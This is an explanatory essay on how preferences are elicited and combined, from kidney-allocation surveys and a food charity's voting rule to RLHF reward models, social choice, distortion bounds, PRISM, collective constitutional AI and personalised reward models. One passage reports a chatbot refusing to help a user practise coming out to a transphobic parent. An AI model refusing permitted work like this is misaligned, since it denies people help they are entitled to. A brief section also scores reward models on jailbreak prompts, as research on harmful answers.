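Each person in the 2017 survey judged each pair of patients once. If 60 per cent choose one patient over another, they could firmly prefer the first while the other 40 per cent firmly prefer the second. It could also be that everyone is unsure and leans slightly towards the first. The Bradley–Terry model fits the same scores in both cases.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks to separate these possibilities. Each session had 60 questions and included the same six pairs of patients. The researchers varied the patients' positions on the screen and the order of their attributes. In the larger of the two studies, they recruited 82 people and analysed the 52 who answered at least half of the questions. Each repeated pair appeared twice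 per session, so a person could judge it up to 20 times.

Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and people almost never changed their minds about them. The other three were harder:

| Patient A | Patient B | Answers for A | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 25 years, 2 elderly dependents, waited 5 years, normal weight | Gains 20 years, 1 elderly dependent, waited 7 years, overweight | 63% | 86% |
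| Gains 10 years, 1 elderly dependent, waited 5 years, underweight | Gains 20 years, no dependents, waited 3 years, obese | 53% | 86% |
| Gains 5 years, no dependents, waited 7 years, normal weight | Gains 10 years, 2 elderly dependents, waited 3 years, obese | 72% | 88% |

The profiles also gave the hours each patient could work after the transplant. Consistency here means how often a person gave their more common answer, so the lowest possible value is 50 per cent. On the hard pairs, people departed from their usual answer about one time in seven or eight. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

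These reversals are worrying when a life is at stake, but most of the near-even split on the second pair came from people who disagreed with each other, not from people who couldn't decide. Average consistency over 20 answers was 86 per cent, whereas it would have been about 59 per cent if everyone had tossed a coin.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the reversals either. On the second pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they went against their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They also reversed themselves more often when a model of their own priorities gave the two patients similar scores. This correlation may be partly an artifact, because the repeated answers helped determine the scores, but it is consistent with the longer response times. Someone who considers two patients equally deserving might also alternate between them without being confused.

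Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed 80 per cent of the time on average, while models of two different people agreed 73 per cent of the time. This small gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the same-person models each used one session, whereas the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, and fewer answers produce less precise models. Even for an imaginary respondent who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions agreed only 89 per cent of the time.

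Hard cases create another problem because they reveal the most about a person's priorities. Choosing a 30-year-old over an otherwise identical 70-year-old reveals little about how someone would weigh ten years of life against a dependent. A system that selects questions to learn as quickly as possible may therefore ask the ones people answer least reliably. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that the value of this approach depends on how much people's answers vary and on the assumptions about their preferences built into the system.

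Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions before basing important policies on the answers. Their samples were small and mostly American. The participants had no stake in the result, so doctors or patients might be either more or less consistent.

### Whether people reason by adding up points

Someone could answer consistently and still reason in a way the model cannot represent. Many models of moral judgement give each attribute a fixed weight and add the results. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about how they would allocate kidneys. Each person compared three pairs of patients and explained their choices aloud. Two of the pairs were based on the first two in the table above.

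Some participants added up points, but 10 of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise changed how an attribute counted. One cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, because losing a parent was terrible for a child whether or not there was a second child. Others counted waiting time only after about five years. The interviewers had told them that people on dialysis, which does the work of the kidneys, live for 5 to 10 years on average.

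Suppose someone treats having any dependents as worth ten extra years of life, and further dependents as worth nothing. A model that adds fixed weights has to value every dependent equally, so it might settle on five years each. It would then make mistakes in both directions:

| Choice | What the person thinks | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A gains 10 years and has 1 dependent, B gains 17 years and has none | A, by 20 to 17 | B, by 17 to 15 |
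| A gains 10 years and has 2 dependents, B gains 13 years and has 1 | B, by 23 to 20 | A, by 20 to 18 |

A designer could fix this particular error by adding a yes-or-no attribute for dependents. Attributes that change each other's importance are harder to handle. One participant chose a patient who would gain only ten years because those years might allow a parent to see a child grow up, so the value of ten years depended on whether the patient had a child. Someone else would need a different correction, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that a realistic model would have to fit each person's way of reasoning as well as the weight they give each attribute.

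People also gave different reasons for using the same attribute. Some thought a long wait showed that a patient needed a kidney urgently. Others saw it as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and others thought whoever had waited longest should simply go first. If dialysis became much less unpleasant, the people concerned about suffering would have a reason to give waiting time less weight, while those who believed in taking turns would not. A model that had learned only the weights could not distinguish between these people.

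Drinking is ambiguous in a similar way. Some interviewees thought it showed whether a patient would look after a new kidney, and others thought that patients who had ignored warnings should be held responsible. In the 2017 survey, respondents generally ranked a heavy drinker below someone with cancer in remission. That ranking could reflect a medical forecast or a judgement about blame. The difference matters to anyone who, like Cohen, cares whether a disadvantage came from choice or bad luck.

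During the interviews, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about something they had said earlier, often while explaining it, and six were unsure of some judgements. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common any of these patterns is, but they show that reasoning which doesn't fit a simple sum is easy to find.

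### A food charity's priorities

The kidney researchers surveyed people who had no part in the exchange, whereas Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked people whom the rule would affect. Lee's team worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters.

Staff members called dispatchers chose where each donation went, sometimes handling more than 100 in a day. A fifth of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity had not intended this, but dispatchers often chose organisations that were convenient or that came to mind. The charity wanted to spread the food more fairly without making its volunteers drive much further.

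There were 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one: three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donor organisations. They judged potential recipients by attributes that came from an earlier study with the charity, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo's *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*. The attributes covered:

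- the travel time between donor and recipient
- the poverty rate, median income and access to fresh food in the neighbourhood the recipient served
- the number of clients it served each month
- how recently and how often it had received donations
- whether the food was common, such as bread, or less common, such as meat or dairy

Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, and the researchers used the answers to train a model of that person's priorities. Those who continued then wrote their own scoring rule, for example by giving points for a high poverty rate. Many answered more comparisons afterwards. Finally, they saw graphs of the model and the rule, without being told which was which, and picked the one that represented them better. Of the 15 who got this far, 10 chose the trained model and five chose their own rule.

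Writing a rule and comparing recipients could bring out different priorities in the same person. One staff member's written rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, but when she compared recipients she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She chose the trained model because it was closer to what mattered in practice, although her rule appealed to her as an ideal. Always keeping the more accurate model would have overruled a man from a recipient organisation. His own rule matched 76 per cent of his later answers and the trained model matched 90 per cent, but he chose his rule because he thought a policy should come from principles, not from case-by-case reactions.

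### Letting the models vote

When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one of the participants asked thought that some groups should have more influence than others. On average they gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 per cent, volunteers 19 per cent and donors 11 per cent. Even most donors thought donors should have the least influence, since their part ends when the food leaves the building.

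This has a large effect on individual influence. Three staff members share 46 votes in every 100, or about 15 each, while eight recipient representatives share 24, or three each. To see how this could change a decision, suppose there are three possible recipients: a pantry close to the donor, one that has waited longest for a donation, and one in the poorest neighbourhood. Suppose also that everyone within a group agrees:

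| Group and its ranking | Closest | Longest wait | Poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff: closest, longest wait, poorest | 46 × 2 = 92 | 46 × 1 = 46 | 0 |
| Recipients: poorest, longest wait, closest | 0 | 24 × 1 = 24 | 24 × 2 = 48 |
| Volunteers: poorest, longest wait, closest | 0 | 19 × 1 = 19 | 19 × 2 = 38 |
| Donors: longest wait, poorest, closest | 0 | 11 × 2 = 22 | 11 × 1 = 11 |
| Total | 92 | 111 | 97 |

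The pantry that has waited longest gets the food. If the 23 participants' votes counted equally instead, the totals would be 6, 29 and 34, and the poorest neighbourhood would get it. Neither total measures how hungry anyone is.

The real groups differed less than these invented ones. All of them gave distance a high weight and favoured recipients in greater need. But staff put much more weight on travel time and the date of the last donation than on anything else, while the other groups spread their weight more evenly. Participants also disagreed about whether to prefer large or small organisations. Staff had assumed volunteers would care most about short drives. Some did, but others gave just as much weight to need.

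Lee and colleagues showed participants the average model for each group. Most reacted well, and several said they sympathized more with the charity after seeing how difficult its decisions were. But one volunteer trusted the charity less when she discovered how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and food access. She still considered the combined rule fair because everyone had helped to make it. If the researchers had pooled everyone's answers from the start, she would not have learned of this disagreement.

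### Testing the food rule

Lee and colleagues ran the finished rule on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with those that dispatchers had actually made:

| | Dispatchers | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to any one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
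| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The learned rule did better than the dispatchers on both fairness and distance, which was possible because their choices had been partly accidental. Much of the improvement in equality may have come from the rule considering every recipient each time. Picking recipients at random spread the food even more evenly but, unlike the learned rule, did not favour poor areas. Lee and colleagues did not test a rule based on the staff's models alone, or one with equal votes, so we can't tell how much the other groups' votes changed the results.

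The test also couldn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips. Lee and colleagues planned to try the system in daily use next. A dispatcher would see the system's twelve highest-ranked recipients and how each group had ranked them, then make the final choice. The University of Texas at Austin's undated *Current Projects* page describes the framework as a project with an international food rescue organisation.

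### Pooled answers and separate models

The kidney and food rules are more alike mathematically than they look. Every kidney respondent judged every pair, so the share of comparisons a profile won is in effect its Borda score, and the fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank the eight profiles in the same order. Keeping separate models does not by itself change the ranking, but it lets the people concerned inspect and correct their own models, decide how much each group's votes should count, and see where they disagree.

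The food participants also knew more about the consequences, but they had a stake in them. A large food pantry could gain by training its model to favour large recipients. Lee and colleagues think such manipulation would be virtually impossible because each model affects many unpredictable decisions, but this seems too confident, since a pantry's size and neighbourhood change little between donations. The better safeguard is that one recipient's model has only about 3 per cent of the votes. People judging kidney patients they will never meet have no such motive to manipulate the result, but they also give up nothing by being impartial and may know little about life on dialysis.

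In the Moral Machine survey (Awad and colleagues, 2018), people chose whom a self-driving car should harm when it had to harm either its passengers or pedestrians. The scenarios varied details such as who those people were. Other researchers then used the answers to train models of individual and group judgements, as Keswani and colleagues describe. Respondents judged strangers from a short list of attributes, as in the kidney survey. But the kidney researchers put their weights into a matching algorithm and simulated who would gain or lose, and Lee and colleagues applied their rule to a charity's records. Lee and colleagues argue that hypothetical dilemmas like those about cars are hard to turn into working technology.

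Designers in both allocation projects limited which facts could count. Freedman and colleagues asked the public to suggest attributes, but they chose the cut-off that excluded having dependents, and their profiles omitted how urgently each patient needed a transplant. Respondents who believed, like Scanlon, that the most urgent claim should come first could not express this. Lee and colleagues left out the addresses and types of recipient organisations because these might suggest the clients' race, sex or age and invite prejudice. That was reasonable, but it also hid what kind of help each organisation gave.

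The food rule also measured need by neighbourhood. One participating food pantry served 500 people a month in an area with a poverty rate of 5 per cent. Its clients presumably needed food as much as other pantries' clients did, but a rule that favours areas with high poverty would rank the pantry low.

Those clients had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally did not know how the food reached them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them instead, and the researchers hoped to include clients later. If Dan relied on a food pantry, staff he had not chosen would have represented him. His relatives could not have increased or reduced his votes.

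Neither set of weights included personal relationships, so Ben loses the advantage he had over Dan when a machine added up everyone's affections. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed suspected that being parents made them favour patients with children, and hoped a computer would be more objective. Others thought that counting dependents was unfair to people who had none. In the food project, a staff member liked having a human dispatcher make the final choice because a person might know that someone at one organisation loved peaches and would bake pies with them.

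A kidney exchange could not work without relationships, however. Omar's wife offers her kidney because she wants him to live, and she will give it to a stranger only if Omar receives one in return. The algorithm makes this a condition of every swap, so her love for Omar counts without giving him a higher score than Priya or Tomas. But patients can enter the exchange only if someone is willing to donate on their behalf. Dan has no family or friends, so he would have to wait for a kidney from elsewhere.

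## One reward model for many raters

Developers of language models learn from pairwise choices much as the kidney researchers did, but they use those choices to shape how one system answers everybody. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a single reward model to all the raters' choices.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

The training has four main steps:

1. The developer trains a model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, and then on examples of good answers.
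2. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Many raters do this for many prompts.
3. The developer fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to all the choices together. For each choice, the fit pays a penalty of log(1 + exp(−(score of the chosen answer − score of the other))), and the developer makes the total penalty as small as possible.
4. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a further penalty for drifting too far from the model in step 1.

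The reward model receives the prompt and the answer but no information about the rater, so when two raters disagree, step 3 treats their choices as noisy readings of one shared standard. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before step 3, which makes a 51 to 49 split look the same as unanimous agreement.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

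Suppose people ask a chatbot how to get through a cold winter. Answer A gives tips on insulation. Answer B gives fewer tips but explains how to claim help with heating bills. Sixty per cent of raters slightly prefer A, valuing it at 1 and B at 0. The other 40 per cent are struggling to pay for heating, and they value A at 0 and B at 10.

If everyone simply picks a favourite, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The penalty in step 3 is smallest when the model predicts exactly that share, so

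Score of A − score of B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The average benefits favour the other answer:

A = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

B = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

This second comparison assumes that the two groups use comparable scales. If the minority just use bigger numbers, and their 10 is really worth 1, the average benefit of B is only 0.4 and A is better. The raters would make the same choices in either case, so the developer would have to learn something else about them, such as who is living in a cold flat, to find out which is true.

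Step 4 can turn a modest lead into near certainty. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × exp(t × score)

where t sets how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. If the chatbot originally gave A and B equally often, the odds of A become 1.5 to the power of t. With t = 1, it gives A 60 per cent of the time, which matches the raters. With t = 5 this rises to 88 per cent, and with t = 10 to 98 per cent. People who need help with their heating bills then almost never hear about it, although 40 per cent of the raters voted for the answer that mentions it.

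### Facts about raters that the reward model never receives

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a similar example. A company asks its customers to rate a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. One question is whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly better for most users but a serious loss for the students who need the grant to afford college.

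Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's income or mood, the day of the week, and whether the instructions asked for the most helpful answer or the least harmful one.

They prove that pooled training still ranks answers by their Borda counts (the share of comparisons each answer wins) when there is hidden context, given unlimited comparisons of random pairs and a separate score for each answer. The order of two answers can therefore depend on a third. Suppose we add answer C, a badly written version of B. Everyone prefers B to C, but the people who need help with their bills still prefer C to A:

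| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, with a fitted score about 0.31 higher than A's, so the reward model predicts that 58 per cent of people would choose B over A. Only 40 per cent actually would, and nobody has changed their mind about either answer. B gained because it was compared with a weak answer that everybody ranked below it. A badly written version of A would have helped A in the same way. The winner depends partly on which answers the language model happened to write in step 2.

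The raters who prefer A could also return it to first place by lying. If they claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40 per cent and C's would rise to 50, leaving A first with 60.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under some mild conditions, pooled training ranks answers by average benefit when people's departures from the average have the same distribution for every answer. The heating example doesn't meet this requirement, because opinions vary far more about B than about A. The researchers also prove that if raters pick their favourites, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. But they warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. A small group of fanatics can value an answer at 10, just as a small group of people in need can.

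Their own proposal is to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of one score. A wide range is a sign that hidden context matters. They tested this on a public dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The researchers then showed the reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

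| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer higher | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model also learned from both halves of the data, but without information about which standard each rater had used. It avoided many harmful answers because their ratings differed between the two standards, which lowered the bottom of their score range. This worked well for jailbreaks, but the same caution might also count against the answer about heating bills, since raters disagree about that one too. A wide range shows that something is missing from the data, but not whether the missing fact is a danger or a need.

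### How much average welfare can be lost

So far the raters have always picked their favourite. If they sometimes waver, their inconsistency carries some information about how strongly they feel. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own valuations. The 60 per cent who value A at 1 then choose it only 73 per cent of the time, while those who value B at 10 almost always choose B:

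| Majority's value for A | Minority's value for B | Share of choices for A | Fitted scores favour | Average benefit (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 44% | B by 0.25 | 0.6, 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 53% | A by 0.11 | 1.2, 4 |
| 2 | 100 | 53% | A by 0.11 | 1.2, 40 |

Wavering is enough to put B ahead in the first row but not in the last two. There, raising the minority's stake from 10 to 100 makes no visible difference, because the minority raters already chose B nearly every time.

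Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad this can get. They measure a training method by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average benefit to the average benefit the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means people might get only half the average benefit they could have had.

They assume that every rater values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Their β is the consistency of the chooser, which was k in the coat example. The main results concern a single prompt and an unlimited number of raters. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

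(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many possible answers. Gölz and colleagues suggest a β of about 4.6, which means that a rater picks their least favourite answer over their favourite 1 per cent of the time. The formula then gives about 2.34.

Suppose 19 per cent of raters value one answer at 1 and another at 0, while 81 per cent value the first at 0 and the second at 0.1. With β = 4.6, the first group chooses the first answer 99 per cent of the time, and the second group chooses it 39 per cent of the time. Overall, the first answer wins about half of the comparisons, so the two answers look equally good. But the average benefit is 0.19 for the first answer and 0.08 for the second. If there were a hundred answers like the second one, you couldn't tell from the pooled comparisons which answer was worth more than twice as much as the rest.

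Pooled reward models do worse than this minimum. If there is no penalty for drifting from the original model, their distortion is at least somewhat above 2.34 and at most the square of that figure, or about 5.5. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a case that works roughly as follows for β = 4.6:

| | Valued by 96% of raters at | Valued by 4% of raters at | Average benefit | Wins against X |
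|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |
| Y | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve X. The reward model then scores Y and Z by how well they do against X, and Z does slightly better because 4 per cent of raters love it. This would not matter if the chatbot could give X, but the penalty can rule X out if the original model almost never wrote it. The training then pushes the chatbot towards Z, although Y has five times the average benefit and would beat Z in about 70 per cent of direct comparisons. So pooled training can favour a very small minority over the majority, in this case because the developer compared the wrong pairs. The loss has no upper limit if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently.

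Nash learning from human feedback avoids these larger losses. It uses no scores and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with or without the penalty, its distortion never exceeds 2.34, the lowest limit any method can guarantee.

These guarantees assume that everyone's valuations run from 0 to 1 and that everyone has the same β. Under those assumptions, someone who chooses more consistently must care more, but that person may just have been less tired, as with Ana and Ben's choices about the coat. If raters always pick their favourites, Nash learning gives everybody answer A in the original heating example, and the average benefit is 0.6 instead of 4.

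Gölz and colleagues also point out that a high average is not enough for fairness. A chatbot could have a high average and still fail the same people every time.

### What people ask for

The amount of welfare at stake depends on how much raters disagree. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples that matched the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants described their backgrounds and what they wanted from a language model, then talked to models and rated the answers. The researchers encouraged conversations about values and controversial subjects, and gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, information that an ordinary reward model lacks.

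One survey question asked participants to write a few sentences telling an AI model how it should always behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these answers by the values they mentioned. Some of their counts were:

| What participants wrote about | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendliness, help and care | 348 | 8 | 6 |
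| Human-like behaviour | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails against harmful content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions, including bias | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness was the only value that close to half of the participants mentioned. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale see this as evidence that different people want different things, but someone who didn't mention truthfulness in 40 words may have taken it for granted. People disagreed most clearly about human-like behaviour and guardrails, where they asked for opposite things. Some wanted a chatbot that felt like a real person, while others found this creepy or feared that it would replace human relationships. If the 207 people with a clear view on this each compared a human-like answer with a more mechanical one, the human-like answer would win 63 per cent of the time, and one reward model would push every user's chatbot in that direction.

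People disagree about guardrails partly because their circumstances differ. Some participants wanted a chatbot to refuse anything that might help someone harm themselves or others. One described a chatbot refusing to help them practise coming out to a transphobic parent. A blanket rule would probably protect some users in danger but fail this one, who may have needed the practice. A vote for or against the refusal would not record the rater's reason.

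Even people who used the same word, such as "truthfulness", sometimes meant different things by it. Some meant plain facts, while others wanted the chatbot to present all sides, rely on experts and reputable sources, or give unpopular views that others would suppress. Two people who ask for the truth could therefore pick opposite answers to a question about vaccines. In one PRISM conversation, a user dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda.

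Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 of the conversations. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it shows a problem that no way of combining votes would solve. Raters may all value accuracy and still choose an inaccurate answer because they don't know the facts.

Some of the disagreement may be easier to resolve than it looks. Participants often attached conditions to their views, for example that a chatbot should not sound human unless the user asks it to. A system that followed this condition could satisfy both sides, but raters cannot express the condition when they can only choose between two finished answers.

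The counts are also imprecise, because two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The participants came from 75 countries, but all spoke English, and few lived in Africa, Asia or South America.

### Choosing the rule on purpose

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers should use the theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind to collect, and how to combine it. Developers already use a voting rule, even if they think they are only estimating a score, so they might as well choose it deliberately.

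The heating example with three answers shows how much can depend on this choice. Sixty per cent of raters rank the answers A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A:

| Method | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all the choices | B | It has the highest Borda count |
| Keep only the majority's choice for each pair | A | It wins both of its contests |
| Nash learning | A | No mix of answers beats it |
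| Compare average benefits | B | The minority gains far more, if the scales match |

The second row uses majority labels in place of split votes, as many developers do when preparing data. Here that step changes the winner, though an engineer may think of it as cleaning the data.

Halpern and colleagues note that language models often write the same answer in several slightly different ways, and that these near-copies can change the scores of other answers. One remedy counts each answer less if there are many others like it, but someone then has to define how similar two answers are.

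A reward model can also rank two answers wrongly even when every rater agrees about them. It has to score all possible answers with one set of parameters, so it cannot adjust the score of one answer without affecting others. For example, if a very crude model could score answers only by their length, and raters usually preferred longer answers, it would score a long answer above a short one even when every rater preferred the short one. Real reward models use much more information than length, but researchers have proved that the same failure can occur in richer models.

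Social choice theory also sets limits on what any rule can do. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever answer the chatbot gives, two thirds of the raters would have preferred the same alternative. Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time. This reflects the disagreement, but each user still gets only one answer, which may be the one they like least.

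In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking of three or more options. If such a rule always ranks one option above another when everyone prefers it, and orders any two options only by how people rank those two, then it makes one person a dictator, whose preferences the group ranking always follows. Pooled training meets the first condition in the ideal case, so it has to break the second, which is why a badly written third answer could move B ahead of A.

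Arrow's theorem applies to rankings that do not show how much anybody cares. If we could compare strengths of preference between people, we could add them up, as in Harsanyi's theorem. But we would again have to ask whether the minority's 10 is really ten times the majority's 1. Arrow's theorem therefore shows that a developer who wants to avoid comparing people has to give up something else, not that combining valuations is hopeless.

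Collecting a little more information from raters would help. If each person makes only one comparison, an even split could mean that raters are indifferent or that they firmly disagree, as with the kidney patients. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish indifference from disagreement, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel. A developer could then favour answers that suit everyone fairly well over answers that half the users love and the other half dislike, or fit separate reward models to different groups or individuals.

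Developers publish little about how they train their models, so it is hard to know how much of this they have adopted. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale wrote that social choice methods had not yet reached widely available models.

### Asking the public to write the principles

In constitutional AI, a method developed by the AI company Anthropic, a language model makes many of the comparisons that human raters would otherwise make, guided by a list of written principles. This gives whoever writes the list much of the influence that raters would have had. Anthropic's early list drew on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and addressed cultural differences through instructions such as avoiding answers that a non-Western audience might find offensive.

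In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write another list. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants proposed statements about how an AI system should behave and voted on each other's. The researchers kept statements with broad support across groups that otherwise voted differently, and turned them into principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own list. The public's list emphasised balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did.

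The researchers then trained one model on each list. The two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, and helpful and harmless behaviour, but the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. On contentious subjects it was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse. Anthropic later reported adding a principle from this work to the list for its Claude 3 models (2024). Under this principle, the models should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

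One added principle is a modest result. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that the exercise, the only one of its kind they could find, included only people in the United States. Keeping only the principles that different groups accept also leaves out whatever divides them, so the resulting list offers little guidance on questions like the one about guardrails. The public chose the principles, but a language model still determined what "balanced" meant in each answer.

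But the participants Anthropic consulted answered a different kind of question from the customers in the Pell Grant example. The customers said what they themselves wanted to read, so a need that most of them didn't share counted as a minority taste. The participants said how a system should treat everybody, and they supported a principle that would benefit people with disabilities, though most of them presumably had none.

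## A separate model for each person

Voting rules and public principles can change whose preferences a pooled reward model follows, but everyone still gets answers from the same model. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should train language models to learn each person's preferences instead of averaging them.

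### The case against the average user

Gârbacea starts from the fact that people can want different answers without any of them being wrong. For example, one person wants a technical idea explained with a formula, another with an analogy. A model fitted to everyone's pooled preferences represents an average user, who may not resemble any actual person.

Simple arithmetic supports her. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on whether answers should be formal, on whether they should be long, and on whether they should include many caveats. If these preferences are unrelated, only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent of people, are in the majority on all three. With ten such preferences, the figure is 0.6 per cent. A chatbot that always followed the majority would suit almost nobody completely, although people would still get six of the ten things they wanted on average.

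She also argues that personalisation helps people with unusual preferences without making anyone else worse off. This is true of preferences about style, but when two people want the same coat or kidney, only one of them can have it.

Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent over ordinary models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks, as evidence that personalisation works. Hundreds of millions of people already use pooled models and seem satisfied, but she argues that they have nothing to compare their chatbot with, and that high average satisfaction can hide the people it serves badly. Most experiments with personal models have used simulated users, and settling the question would require results from real ones.

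### Inferring a hidden variable from a few choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe an influential method that works as follows:

1. The developer collects comparisons between answers and records which ones came from the same person. The method needs no other information about anybody.
2. A part of the system called the encoder reads several of one person's comparisons and turns them into a short list of numbers, z, with an estimate of how uncertain each number is. This is the hidden variable, and it stands for whatever makes this person choose differently from others.
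3. The reward model takes z along with the prompt and the answer, so the same answer can score differently for different people. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into predicted choices.
4. The developer trains both parts together to predict people's choices, with a penalty for moving z away from a standard bell curve. The encoder therefore has a reason to treat people differently only when this improves the predictions.
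5. A new user answers between two and eight questions, and the encoder works out their z.

A simplified case shows why a few answers can be enough. Suppose half of all users like short answers, half like long ones, and everyone picks their favourite kind 80 per cent of the time. If Ana picks the short answer three times in a row, the probability that she likes short answers is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 ≈ 98 per cent

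Three answers tell us this much only because we already knew what kinds of people there were. Someone unlike anybody in the training data would get the z of whoever gave similar answers.

Poddar and colleagues also dealt with the missing unit in the Bradley–Terry model. The scores fitted for different people varied widely in size, which made it hard to train one simulated robot to serve them all. They replaced each score with the average probability that the person would choose that option over the others. This is a personal version of the Borda count, and it puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1. The change made the robot easier to train, but if an option scores 0.9 for both Ana and Ben, it still doesn't necessarily matter equally to them.

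They tested the method on simulated people. In one language test, each simulated user belonged to a type that cared about a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and always picked the answer with the higher rating for it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the test with newer language models. The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly:

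| Simulated users | Tested by | Pooled model | Hidden variable | Kim and Kim's repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | Poddar and colleagues | 49.8% | 74.8% | – |
| Four types | Poddar and colleagues | 53.5% | 61.5% | – |
| Two types | Kim and Kim | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Four types | Kim and Kim | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |

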